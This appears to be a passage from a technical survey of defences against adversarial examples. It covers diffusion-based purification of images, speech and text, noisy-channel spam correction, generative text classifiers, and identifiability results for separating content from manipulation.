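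The paper's best CIFAR-10 classifier reached 56% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73% on clean images. The paper states that both figures are below those of the best adversarially trained networks, and presents the method as a low-compute alternative for people who lack the resources for adversarial training.

The results suggest that the random noise made the attacks less effective. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 81.0% accuracy on clean images, 81.3% under ten steps of PGD, 60.6% under twenty steps and 4.0% under AutoAttack. The ten-step attack evidently had no effect, yet it was the only attack used for the ImageNet results, where the two classifiers kept 46.3% and 39.0% accuracy. Another CIFAR-10 classifier scored 33.4% under APGD, an improved version of PGD, but 46.0% under AutoAttack, which includes APGD and should reduce accuracy at least as much on the same images.

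Huang and colleagues re-tested that last classifier in 2026 with an attack that averaged over the random noise, and its accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also trained a linear classifier on frozen diffusion features and kept the noise fixed during the test, so that randomness could not inflate its measured robustness. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it needed adversarial training to compete with robust networks at the usual perturbation budget.

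## Speech and text, 2001 to 2026

Speech researchers treated the original input as a hidden variable three years before Dalvi and colleagues did so for spam. A recogniser trained on clean recordings makes many mistakes in a noisy place such as an airport. One remedy is to model the clean speech, the noise and the channel as separate latent variables and infer the clean speech from the recording. The channel is whatever changes the sound on its way to the recogniser, such as a cheap microphone or a telephone line. Frey, Deng and colleagues (2001) took this approach in *ALGONQUIN*, which is also the name of their method.

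### How speech and noise mix

The program cuts a recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds and measures the energy in each frequency band. If the speech and noise waves are not in step with each other, their energies roughly add. For one band of one frame, let $x$, $n$ and $x'$ be the logarithms of the energy of the clean speech, the noise and the recording, and let $h$ be the logarithm of the channel's effect. Then

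$$e^{x'} \approx e^{h+x} + e^{n}, \quad\text{or}\quad x' \approx h + x + \ln\left(1+e^{\,n-h-x}\right)$$

If the channel has no effect ($h = 0$), speech at 5 with noise at 3 gives a reading of 5.13, and so does speech at 3 with noise at 5. The reading depends mostly on the louder source but does not show which source that was.

Frey and colleagues therefore gave the program prior knowledge of both speech and noise. Their model of clean speech has 256 typical spectra, each with its own spread, and their noise model has between 1 and 16. For steady noise, they fitted the noise model to the first 50 silent frames of each recording.

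### Inferring the clean speech

The program estimates the clean speech as the average of $x$ under

$$p(x|x') \;\propto\; \int\!\!\int p(x'|x,n,h)\,p(x,n,h)\,dn\,dh$$

The integral has no simple form because the mixing equation is curved. For each pairing of a typical speech spectrum with a typical noise spectrum, the program replaces the curve with a straight line at its current estimate, solves the easier problem to get a new estimate, and repeats this a few times. It then averages the answers, giving more weight to pairings that explain the recording well.

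The slope of that line with respect to the speech is

$$\frac{e^{h+x}}{e^{h+x}+e^{n}}$$

which is the share of the energy that comes from speech. In a band where speech supplies nearly all the energy, the estimate follows the recording. Where noise drowns the speech out, the slope is close to zero, and the estimate stays near the typical spectrum.

ALGONQUIN passes only this estimate to the recogniser, with no indication of how reliable it is. The general formula would weigh every plausible original instead. Kristjansson (2002), one of the ALGONQUIN team, proposed what he called uncertainty decoding in his thesis, *Speech Recognition in Adverse Environments*. He derived it from inference in the probability model of noisy speech.

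### Results on noisy speech

Frey and colleagues added noise to readings from the *Wall Street Journal* and measured the word error rate, the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken. Without noise, the recogniser's rate was 4.9%. Spectral subtraction, the usual method at the time, subtracts a single estimate of the noise from every frame.

| | White noise | Office noise | Aircraft engine shutting down |
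|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 55.1% | 20.2% | 28.8% |
| Spectral subtraction | 33.8% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| ALGONQUIN | 15.3% | 9.1% | 12.6% |
| Recogniser retrained on the same noise | 14.0% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Recogniser retrained on ALGONQUIN's output | 9.9% | 7.2% | 8.5% |

The engine noise changes quickly, and its harmonics resemble those of speech. With one typical spectrum in its noise model, ALGONQUIN had an error rate of 29.4%, slightly worse than with no cleaning. Using four spectra reduced the error rate to 18.2%, and using sixteen reduced it to 12.6%. A noise model with too little variety can therefore increase errors even when nobody has manipulated the input.

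In a second *ALGONQUIN* paper, Frey, Kristjansson and colleagues also used the speech frames to refine the noise model. The program infers the speech and noise in every frame, refits the noise model to the result, and repeats. This maximises an approximation to a lower bound on the log-probability of the recording, while the speech model stays fixed. With a single noise spectrum, the refinement reduced the error rate on engine noise from 30.0% to 21.8%. Deep CAMA's fine-tuning similarly updates only part of the model, but it needs a batch of inputs, whereas ALGONQUIN needs one recording. Kristjansson, Frey and Deng extended the method in *Joint Estimation of Noise and Channel Distortion in a Generalized EM Framework* to learn the channel at the same time as the noise.

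### Why a model of accidents fails against an attack

An attacker's perturbation, unlike the noise in ALGONQUIN, depends on what the speaker says and on how the recogniser works. The attacker can also leave the silent frames untouched, so that a noise model fitted to them contains no trace of the attack.

The mixing equation also fails, because it assumes that the speech and the added noise are uncorrelated. Suppose a perturbation has a tenth of the amplitude of the speech in some band, and so a hundredth of its energy. The equation predicts that the log-energy will rise by 0.01. But it rises by 0.19 if the attacker aligns the perturbation with the speech wave, and falls by 0.21 if the attacker then inverts the perturbation. Both changes are about twenty times as large as the predicted one, and under the equation added noise can never lower the energy. ALGONQUIN allows for some error in the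 equation but treats it as random.

Frey and colleagues tested only accidental noise, so this is a prediction from the model's assumptions. The closest evidence comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), who attacked a classifier of spoken digits in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. Smoothing the waveform, lowering its sampling rate or filtering out some frequencies left accuracy at 1% or less after 100 steps of PGD. They also tried a neural network for separating sounds, which they had trained to remove perturbations made in advance. With this network, accuracy was 98% on clean recordings, but only 13% under ten steps of PGD on the whole system and 1% under seventy. Further training against attacks on the whole system raised accuracy under seventy steps to 41%.

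### AudioPure

Wu and colleagues proposed AudioPure, which applies purification to sound using a diffusion model of speech waveforms. By default it uses only the first three of the model's 200 noise levels.

The table gives accuracy on spoken digits. The $L_\infty$ attack had a budget of 0.002 and the $L_2$ attack a budget of 0.253. Both used 100 steps of PGD and knowledge of the defence. The FAKEBOB attack uses only the system's outputs.

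| | Clean | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training ($L_\infty$) | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

Wu and colleagues also tried cleaning the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy over time and frequency, with a diffusion model designed for images. This version reached 71% under the $L_\infty$ attack and 49% under the $L_2$ attack. They suggest that the spectrogram contains less information than the waveform.

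The right amount of noise depends on the strength of the attack, which a defender does not know in advance. Under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.002, accuracy was 94% after cleaning from the first noise level and 67% after cleaning from the tenth. With a budget eight times as large, accuracy was 0% from the first level and 63% from the tenth.

The 84% is best treated as an upper limit. In one test, Wu and colleagues averaged gradients over the defence's randomness, which barely lowered AudioPure's accuracy. But they computed the gradients with the adjoint method, which Lee and Kim later found had overstated DiffPure's robustness on images. AudioPure uses only three denoising steps, so direct gradients should fit in memory and a stricter test would take little compute. AudioPure also did less well on a second dataset, which has four spoken keywords. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy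 there from 91% to 61%.

AudioPure's results on ten digits also do not show how well purification would work for transcribing sentences, where an attacker can aim for any of a vast number of wrong transcripts.

### Cleaning recordings for a deepfake detector

In October 2026, Kayhan and Yan applied purification to detectors of synthetic speech in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. The attacker perturbs a fake recording so that the detector accepts it as genuine. Purification is risky here because it may remove both the perturbation and the faint traces that identify a fake.

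The DGAP method first cleans each recording lightly and measures how far the detector's score moves. A large drop suggests that the score depended on a fragile perturbation, so DGAP then cleans the original recording strongly. Otherwise it passes the recording on unchanged.

Researchers report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts fake speech at the same rate as it rejects genuine speech. The table gives this rate for two detectors under an $L_\infty$ attack, first when the attacker ignores the defence and then when the attacker targets it. Quantisation rounds each value in the waveform to a coarser scale.

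| | AASIST, defence ignored | AASIST, defence targeted | RawGAT-ST, defence ignored | RawGAT-ST, defence targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Quantisation | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| DiffPure | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| DGAP | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

When the attacker knew about the defence, simple rounding protected AASIST better than either diffusion method. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP beat DiffPure by only about one recording in 120. The attacker succeeded mainly by keeping the change in score just below DGAP's threshold, so DGAP flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, down from over 90%.

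These figures may still overstate the defences' robustness. The attack used BPDA, which had made image purifiers look more robust than they were, and ran for only 20 steps, although attacking RawGAT-ST had taken 100 in the earlier test. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. DGAP is also slow. With AASIST, it took about 8 seconds to process an ordinary recording and 45 seconds to process an attacked one.

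DGAP uses its perturbation flag only to decide how strongly to clean a recording. With an attacker model, the flag would also count as evidence of a fake, because here, as with spam, only someone passing off a fake has a reason to add a perturbation. DGAP flagged 93% of attacked fakes with AASIST but only 5% of unaltered recordings, so a flag was about 18 times as common among attacked fakes. It was still nearly six times as common when the attacker targeted the defence.

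Other methods need attacked recordings for training. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes one, DAP, for systems that check a speaker's identity. DAP denoises the attacked recording directly, without adding noise first. This gives better sound quality but takes longer and requires a large collection of attacked audio.

### What changes when the input is text

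An attacker can change every pixel of an image or every moment of a recording by an imperceptible amount. Text is discrete, so the attacker has to substitute, misspell, insert or delete something, and a reader may notice.

Even a few edits can change the meaning of a text. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" makes a positive review negative, so a classifier is correct to change its answer. A perturbation budget for text would have to exclude such edits, but they cannot be distinguished from edits that preserve the meaning by counting words.

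The defender has to consider very many possible originals. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word message has about 200,000 possible originals if the attacker substituted one word and about 19 billion if he substituted two. The attacker also has to search, because gradients don't directly identify a replacement word.

Purification also needs a different kind of noise for text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes MaskPure, a method by Gietz and Kalita that makes several copies of a text, hides random words in each and has a language model fill the gaps. Gietz and Kalita report that MaskPure matched or beat other defences of its time without adversarial training. But if it hides 30% of the words, an edit to any one word survives in 70% of the copies on average. The language model may also change the meaning, since it could fill the gap in "the film was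 ___ good" with either "very" or "not". The survey recommends testing MaskPure and a related method, DiffuseDef, with adaptive attacks.

### Correcting deliberate misspellings

Spelling correction has its own version of the general formula, known as the noisy-channel model:

$$p(x|x') \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(x'|x)$$

Here $x$ is the intended word and $x'$ is what the sender typed. A language model supplies $p(x)$, and a table of common typing errors can supply $p(x'|x)$. The program picks the most probable $x$ given $x'$ and passes it to the classifier. This method applies purification to words and has the same weakness as other forms of purification.

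Suppose 40% of mail is spam, and the word "loan" is intended in 10% of spam and 1% of other mail. Spammers write it as "l0an", with a zero, one time in ten. Honest senders do so by accident one time in 10,000. A filter that has never seen "l0an" and ignores it leaves the probability of spam at 40%. A filter that corrects the spelling first sees "loan" and reports 87%. Bayes' rule with both misspelling rates gives

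$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.01 \times 0.0001} \approx 99.99\%$$

Correcting a misspelling recovers the word but discards the evidence that someone disguised it. If the corrector is designed only for accidental slips, a spammer can also look for a misspelling that people read correctly but the program changes into an innocent word. A better approach is to use a separate misspelling probability for each class, $p(x'|x,y)$, and sum over the possible originals instead of choosing one. The spammer can respond by using only misspellings that honest senders often make, which removes the extra evidence but also limits his choice.

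### Generative text classifiers and their latent variables

Text does not need the latent variables that image models do, because a language model can predict each word from the class and the words before it:

$$\log p(x|y) = \sum_{i} \log p(x_i\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,y)$$

The classifier runs the language model once for each class and applies Bayes' rule. This gives the model's exact log-probability, with no evidence lower bound and no inference network to attack.

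A text classifier can still have latent variables. A variable $z$ for topic or style would give $p(x|y) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x|y,z)$, and a further variable $m$ could represent the attacker's edits. In text diffusion models, the latent variables are partly hidden versions of the text. Training hides more and more words until none are visible, and the model learns to restore them using a bound on the log-probability. The words are hidden at random, so these variables do not represent an attacker's edits.

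### The 2025 comparison of text classifiers

In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared generative and discriminative transformers, the networks behind current language models. They trained every model from scratch on nine public collections of text, including film reviews, news and tweets, and varied the models' size and the amount of training data across 2,835 runs.

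The old rule that generative classifiers do better with little data and discriminative ones with plenty held only for some model sizes. With a single layer, only the discriminative model kept improving as data increased. With twelve layers, the generative language model and the diffusion model did better on small training sets, while a model trained to fill in hidden words, including the label, did best on large ones.

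Kasa and colleagues then deleted random words or replaced them with random ones. The table gives the share of words they had to change before a model's score fell by 10%, so a higher figure means the model tolerated more changes.

| | Deletion, 12 layers | Deletion, 6 layers | Replacement, 12 layers | Replacement, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51.1% | 47.8% | 32.2% | 37.8% |
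| Generative, by Bayes' rule | 37.8% | 46.7% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Fills in hidden words | 34.4% | 46.7% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 53.3% | 35.6% | 34.4% |

The diffusion model did best in three of the four columns, probably because it learns by restoring missing words. But Kasa and colleagues hid the label at the end of the text and had the model fill it in, so they were not using it as a generative classifier in the sense of Bayes' rule. In their set-up it also produced only a label, without a graded probability, so a filter could not use it to weigh how serious different mistakes are, as ACRA does. The model that used Bayes' rule was less tolerant than the discriminative one in every column.

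The comparison includes no attacks, and tolerance of random noise is as poor a guide to robustness against them as it was for images. If a review's classification depends on a single word, replacing 30% of the words at random leaves that word intact 70% of the time, but an attacker will deliberately replace it.

### Shortcuts and natural shifts

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) took a more favourable view of generative classifiers in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. (This is Alexander Li, not Yingzhen Li, who worked on deep Bayes classifiers.) A shortcut is a feature that usually accompanies a class but doesn't determine it. For example, if a collection of celebrity photographs includes few blond men, a network trained to recognise blond hair may learn to label every man "not blond".

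The experiments used five standard benchmarks in which the shortcut fails for some groups or the data come from a new source. The classifier for images was a diffusion model, and the one for text was a language model with a special symbol for the class in front of each comment. The task in the text benchmark, CivilComments, is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and classifiers tend to treat mentions of certain demographic groups as a sign of toxicity.

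The columns for ordinary data compare the generative classifier with a discriminative one trained in the standard way. The columns for shifted data compare it with whichever of four discriminative methods did best on each benchmark. They give accuracy on the worst-classified group, on data from a new source, or on a combination of the two.

| | Ordinary data, discriminative | Ordinary data, generative | Shifted data, discriminative | Shifted data, generative |
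|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue from a new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five shifts, but on text it led by only 3.3 points on the worst group and trailed by 10.8 points on ordinary comments. Its 61.4% accuracy is also not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

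Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to what each model has to learn. Once a discriminative model classifies most training examples correctly using the shortcut, its loss on them is almost zero, so further training does little to teach it other features. A generative model has to account for the whole input. They also tested another explanation, that modelling text simply teaches better features, by training a discriminative model of the same design to predict the comment as well as the label. Predicting the text helped only when the model received the class first. Accuracy on the worst group was 61.4% for the generative classifier, compared with 35.4% for the discriminative model with the extra task and 35.7% without it.

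These are natural shifts that nobody chose to cause errors. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness to attacks does not carry over to natural shifts. There is also no reason to assume that robustness to natural shifts carries over to attacks. Kasa and colleagues found that generative language models did not tolerate even random noise especially well.

A simulation by Li and colleagues suggests why the advantage might not survive an attack. They generated data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many features of pure noise. A generative classifier barely used the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until trained on thousands. But when they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. Its advantage came from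 favouring the features that were most consistent in training. An attacker can make those features inconsistent, as spammers did to naive Bayes by adding innocent words.

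## When content and manipulation can be told apart

A model that splits an input into content and manipulation may learn a wrong split that fits the data as well as the right one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, up to stated ambiguities. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind will not settle its value.

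Given an altered input $x'$, an operator might want to recover the latent variables that produced it, the original input, or only the probability of each class. The class probabilities require the least information, because Bayes' rule computes them from $p(y)$ and $p(x'|y)$ alone. Two models can therefore infer a different original for every altered input and still give the same class probabilities.

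For example, when spammers add the word to half of the spam that lacks it, the one-word filter from earlier can correctly estimate a 0.38 probability that a message with the word is spam. But it cannot distinguish spam that originally contained the word (10 out of every 55 spam messages with the word) from spam to which the word was added. With enough labelled examples of attacked mail, a discriminative classifier could learn the 0.38 without modelling the manipulation.

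### Two explanations for the same mail

Suppose the operator knows that the word appears in 10% of untampered spam and 60% of other mail, but has no labels for current mail. The word now appears in 58% of messages. At least two explanations fit:

| | Spammers add the word to 50% of the spam that lacks it | Spammers add the word to 51.9% of the spam that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mail that is spam | 40% | 60% |
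| Spam with the word, as a share of all mail | 22% | 34% |
| Other mail with the word, as a share of all mail | 36% | 24% |
| All mail with the word | 58% | 58% |
| Probability of spam if the word is present | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Probability of spam if the word is absent | 0.43 | 0.62 |

A filter that blocks any message more likely than not to be spam would block nothing under one explanation and everything under the other. A million more unlabelled messages would make the 58% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

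The difficulty is that there is one equation for two unknowns. If $\pi$ is the spam share and $a$ is the attack rate, then

$$\pi\,(0.1+0.9a) + 0.6\,(1-\pi) = 0.58$$

Every spam share from 4% to 100% satisfies this for some attack rate. The probability that a message with the word is spam could therefore be anything from below 1% to 100%.

The operator could tell the two cases apart by labelling a random sample of current mail. Among 100 messages, about 40 would be spam in one case and 60 in the other, give or take 5. A second word could also help if spammers don't manipulate it. If it appears in 50% of spam and 5% of other mail, it will appear in 23% of all mail when 40% of mail is spam and 32% when 60% is. The operator could also assume that the spam share is still 40%, as it was before the attack, but couldn't use the equation to check that.

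### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

The same problem arises with continuous latent variables. Suppose content $c$ and manipulation $m$ are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Define

$$c^* = \frac{c+m}{\sqrt2}, \qquad m^* = \frac{c-m}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent standard Gaussians, and a decoder can convert them back to $c$ and $m$ before producing the input. A model that uses $c^*$ as its content variable therefore fits the data perfectly, although half of the variation in $c^*$ comes from the manipulation.

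*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes this rotation as an old problem in statistics. The problem can be solved if the inputs are linear mixtures of non-Gaussian latent variables, because rotating those variables generally makes them dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover the original variables.

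That solution fails for nonlinear mixtures, such as those a neural network can produce. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999) that there are infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

The construction behind the result works for any two measurements, such as height and weight. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height:

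$$u = P(\text{weight} \leq w \mid \text{height} = h)$$

At every height, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height. Height and $u$ together determine weight, so they explain the data completely. But weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight explain the data equally well. Neither pair has to be the real cause of anything. The same construction applied to images could treat the brightness of a single pixel as the "content" and everything else as the "manipulation".

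Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, which means giving each underlying factor its own latent variable. They showed that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled inputs without assumptions about both the models and the data. The rotation suggests why. If we convert each factor to a percentile and then to a Gaussian value, rotate the results, and undo the two conversions, the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of the old factors.

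Locatello and colleagues found in experiments that training methods enforced the properties their losses rewarded, but the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model has separated content from manipulation.

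### Labels that change the causes

One way to rule out the wrong solutions is to observe an extra variable that affects the latent variables, such as the time or source of each input. The latent variables must be independent given this extra variable, and their distributions must differ enough between its values.

In the rotated Gaussian example, suppose the variance of $m$ is 1 on weekdays and 9 at weekends, while the variance of $c$ is always 1. On weekdays $c^*$ and $m^*$ are independent, but at weekends their covariance is $(1-9)/2 = -4$. The rotated solution therefore violates the independence assumption, so the model can reject it.

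*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) trains a network to distinguish real pairs of inputs and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. To succeed, the network has to learn how the label affects the latent variables. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to variational autoencoders, so that training can use the ELBO. The encoder receives the label as well as the input.

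The class can serve as the label only if content and manipulation are independent within each class. This condition fails when, for example, a spammer adds the most padding to his most blatant advertisements.

### Two versions of the same input

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, use pairs of inputs with the same content $c$ but different style $s$. They do not try to recover each latent variable separately. Their aim is block-identifiability, which means that the recovered content $\hat c$ satisfies

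$$\hat c = h(c)$$

for some invertible function $h$. The recovered variables may rearrange the true content, but they contain all of it and nothing else.

One of their theorems concerns an encoder $g$ trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two versions. The first term penalises any difference between their encodings, so $g$ cannot depend on anything that changes. A constant encoder would also satisfy that term, so the second rewards high entropy, which spreads the encodings out and makes $g$ keep all the content.

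The theorem requires a smooth, invertible function from latent variables to inputs and a known number of content variables. The content must be identical in both versions of an input, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. Unlike most earlier results, the theorem allows style to depend on content, which matters when an adversary treats classes differently.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the encoder's output explained at least 98% of the variation in content. Rendered images of seven kinds of object were harder. When the two versions of an image differed only in colour, a classifier using the learned content identified 42% of the objects. When they were small crops of the same image, it identified 14%, no better than guessing. The crops kept their colours, so the encoder could match them by colour alone. When the crops also differed in colour,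 the classifier identified all of the objects.

An operator can make pairs of clean and manipulated inputs by simulating attacks on the clean ones. The result then applies to the simulated changes, but real attackers rarely supply the original input.

### Separate collections without pairs

In *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) separate content from style using only two or more collections with different styles, such as digits written by different people. Their method learns an invertible encoder whose content output has the same distribution in every collection and is independent of its style output. They prove that this recovers content and style as separate blocks, even if the number of variables in each is unknown.

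The true content must also have the same distribution in every collection and be independent of style, and the styles must vary enough between collections. If digits slant differently in two collections but have the same range of stroke widths, the method could mistake stroke width for content.

Their formal version of this last condition seems too strict, because it requires that no range of styles be equally common in every collection. If slant averages 0 degrees in one collection and 10 degrees in the other, with the same bell-shaped spread, any range centred on 5 degrees is equally common in both. The claim that two collections can be enough therefore depends on a weaker condition than the one they state.

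For the spam filter, the two collections might be mail from before and after the attack. Requiring the same content distribution means assuming that the spam share has not changed, which leaves only the 40% explanation. But the manipulation depends on the content, because spammers alter only spam.

### Labelled perturbations

Biologists face a similar problem when they switch off genes and measure how cells respond. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, model each experiment as

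$$x' = f(z + Wa)$$

where $z$ describes an untreated cell, $a$ records which perturbations the experimenters applied, and $W$ gives the shift that each one causes.

The data provably determine the latent space and the observed shifts up to a rotation or reflection. This requires an invertible $f$, Gaussian latent variables, a known number of latent dimensions, and at least as many independent shifts as latent dimensions. Every cell in an experiment must also receive the same shift.

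The model can then predict the effects of combining perturbations that appear in its training data. If switching off gene 1 shifts the latent variables by (1, 0) and switching off gene 2 shifts them by (0, 1), switching off both shifts them by (1, 1). But the model cannot predict the effect of switching off gene 3 if that gene was not switched off in any experiment, even if the effect is also (1, 1).

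Small effects are another difficulty. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that most proofs about perturbation experiments assume that the perturbations reach every latent variable. One standard data set has about 284 perturbations but about 19,000 measured genes. The few genes that respond contribute little to the overall fit, so a model can ignore them or mix them with the unchanged background. A generative model may overlook a small adversarial perturbation just as easily.

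### Splitting a signal from an attack

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, study attacks directly. They assume that the observed input is a sum, $x' = x + \delta$, and build a dictionary for each part. The signal dictionary $D_s$ contains training images grouped by class. The attack dictionary $D_a$ contains perturbations computed for training images, grouped by class and type of attack. The program then looks for the cheapest way to reproduce the input:

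$$\min_{c_s,\,c_a}\; \sum_i \|c_s[i]\|_2 + \sum_{i,j}\|c_a[i][j]\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a$$

Here $i$ is the class and $j$ is the type of attack. Penalizing each group favors solutions that use only one group of images and one group of attacks.

Thaker and colleagues prove that the program finds the right class and attack type exactly when the correct explanation always has a lower objective value than any wrong one. This holds if the correct groups cover their own subspace well and all the other groups point in sufficiently different directions.

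For example, suppose class A images lie along one axis, class B images along another, and attacks on A along a third. The input (2, 0, 0.5) is then an A image of size 2 with an attack of size 0.5. But an attacker who wants A mistaken for B has good reason to move the input in B's direction. Suppose instead that attacks on A point along the B axis and attacks on B along the A axis. The input (2, 0.5, 0) could then be an A image of size 2 with an attack of size 0.5, or a B image of size 0.5 with an attack of size 2. Both explanations have an objective value of 2.5, so the program cannot distinguish them.

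The case for using a dictionary of known attacks is that ReLU networks are linear within each of many small regions, so the gradient at a new image should be a combination of gradients at training images in the same region. This argument applies directly to $L_2$ attacks that follow the gradient, but not to $L_\infty$ attacks, because they use only the gradient's signs, which do not combine in this way.

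Thaker and colleagues tested the method on faces of 38 people under varying light and on MNIST digits. The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels.

| | Ordinary network | Signal dictionary only | Both dictionaries | Attack type identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, $L_\infty$, 0.02 | 15.1% | 79% | 97% | 52% |
| Faces, $L_2$, 0.75 | 4.2% | 51% | 96% | 76% |
| Faces, $L_1$, 15 | 53.7% | 81% | 96% | 39% |
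| Digits, $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 0.03% | 54% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Digits, $L_2$, 2 | 44.1% | 76% | 85.3% | 46% |
| Digits, $L_1$, 10 | 42.0% | 75% | 86.0% | 36.6% |

Modelling the attack clearly helped. The method recovered the class much more easily than the manipulation. On faces, it nearly always found the right person but identified the type of attack only 56% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

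On digits, the method averaged 82.8% accuracy over the three attacks, compared with 73.6% for the best adversarially trained network. The attack dictionary helped less against attacks it did not contain, and slightly reduced accuracy on two of them.

The attacks targeted the ordinary network, but an adaptive attacker would target the two-dictionary method by looking for perturbations that resemble another class or lie outside the attack dictionary.

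### What an adversary does to the conditions

| Extra information | What it can recover | How an adversary can break the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A label that affects the latent variables | Each latent variable, up to simple transformations | He matches the manipulation to the content |
| Two versions of each input | Content as a block | He never reveals the original, or he changes the content |
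| Collections with different styles | Content and style as blocks | He alters only some classes, or changes how common they are |
| Labelled perturbations | The latent space up to rotation or reflection, and the effects of known perturbations and their combinations | He chooses a different change for each input, or invents a new one |
| Dictionaries of images and attacks | The class and type of attack | He makes one class resemble another |

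The results in the first four rows also assume that, apart from random noise in some of the models, every observed input has exactly one explanation. A good disguise violates this assumption. In the spam filter, a word the spammer added looks the same as one that was always there, so no function can recover the original message from the observed one.

The theorems also describe a model that fits unlimited data perfectly. A real model can be wrong about rare inputs with almost no loss of fit, as Fetaya and colleagues showed with their high-dimensional ball, and an adversary looks for those inputs.

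Adaptation is less of a problem if the adversary only changes how often he uses known manipulations. A model that has learned what each manipulation does only needs to estimate the new frequencies. If he invents a new manipulation, the old data do not determine its effect.

### Deep CAMA's two variables

When deep CAMA trains on both clean and altered digits, the clean digits show how other causes $z$, such as writing style, affect an unaltered image. But the clean digits do not determine what $z$ means when the manipulation $m$ is not zero.

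Suppose the true model uses the same style codes for shifted and centred digits. Another model could reverse the codes for shifted digits, so that a code for thin strokes in a centred digit means thick strokes in a shifted one. Because $z$ follows a symmetric Gaussian distribution, both models produce the same distribution of images for each class and the same class probabilities. However, they recover different originals from a shifted digit. Setting $m$ to zero would turn a thick shifted digit into a thick centred one in the true model, but into a thin centred one in the second.

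Deep CAMA recovered plausible centred digits, probably because keeping the same codes is easier for its networks. Pairs showing the same digit before and after a shift would provide firmer evidence.

Fine-tuning on unlabelled images could also swap two equally common classes without fitting the images any worse, as with the unpaired road signs in sun and snow. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that earlier models offer no guarantee of identifying their latent variables. One of these models has a manipulation variable and appears to be deep CAMA.

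### CausalDiff's mild conditions

CausalDiff separates features $s$ that determine the class from other features $z$. Zhang and colleagues say that such models are identifiable under mild conditions, citing Liu and colleagues. The cited theorem guarantees that a model can learn an $s$ equivalent to the true one from a single labelled collection, even if $s$ and $z$ are correlated, but its conditions are not mild for this use.

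The theorem requires that an invertible function maps $s$ and $z$ to the noise-free input, that the noise is additive, and that the model exactly matches the distribution of inputs and labels. It also requires that no feature in $s$ completely determines one in $z$. For example, if every desk in the data is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom, it is impossible to tell whether the labels refer to the furniture or the room.

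It also requires different values of $s$ to give different class probabilities. CausalDiff's toy data break this condition, because the eight numbers in $s$ produce a single score, and the label depends only on whether that score is above the median. Photographs probably break it too, since two clear pictures of horses can have different ears and noses but the same near-certain label.

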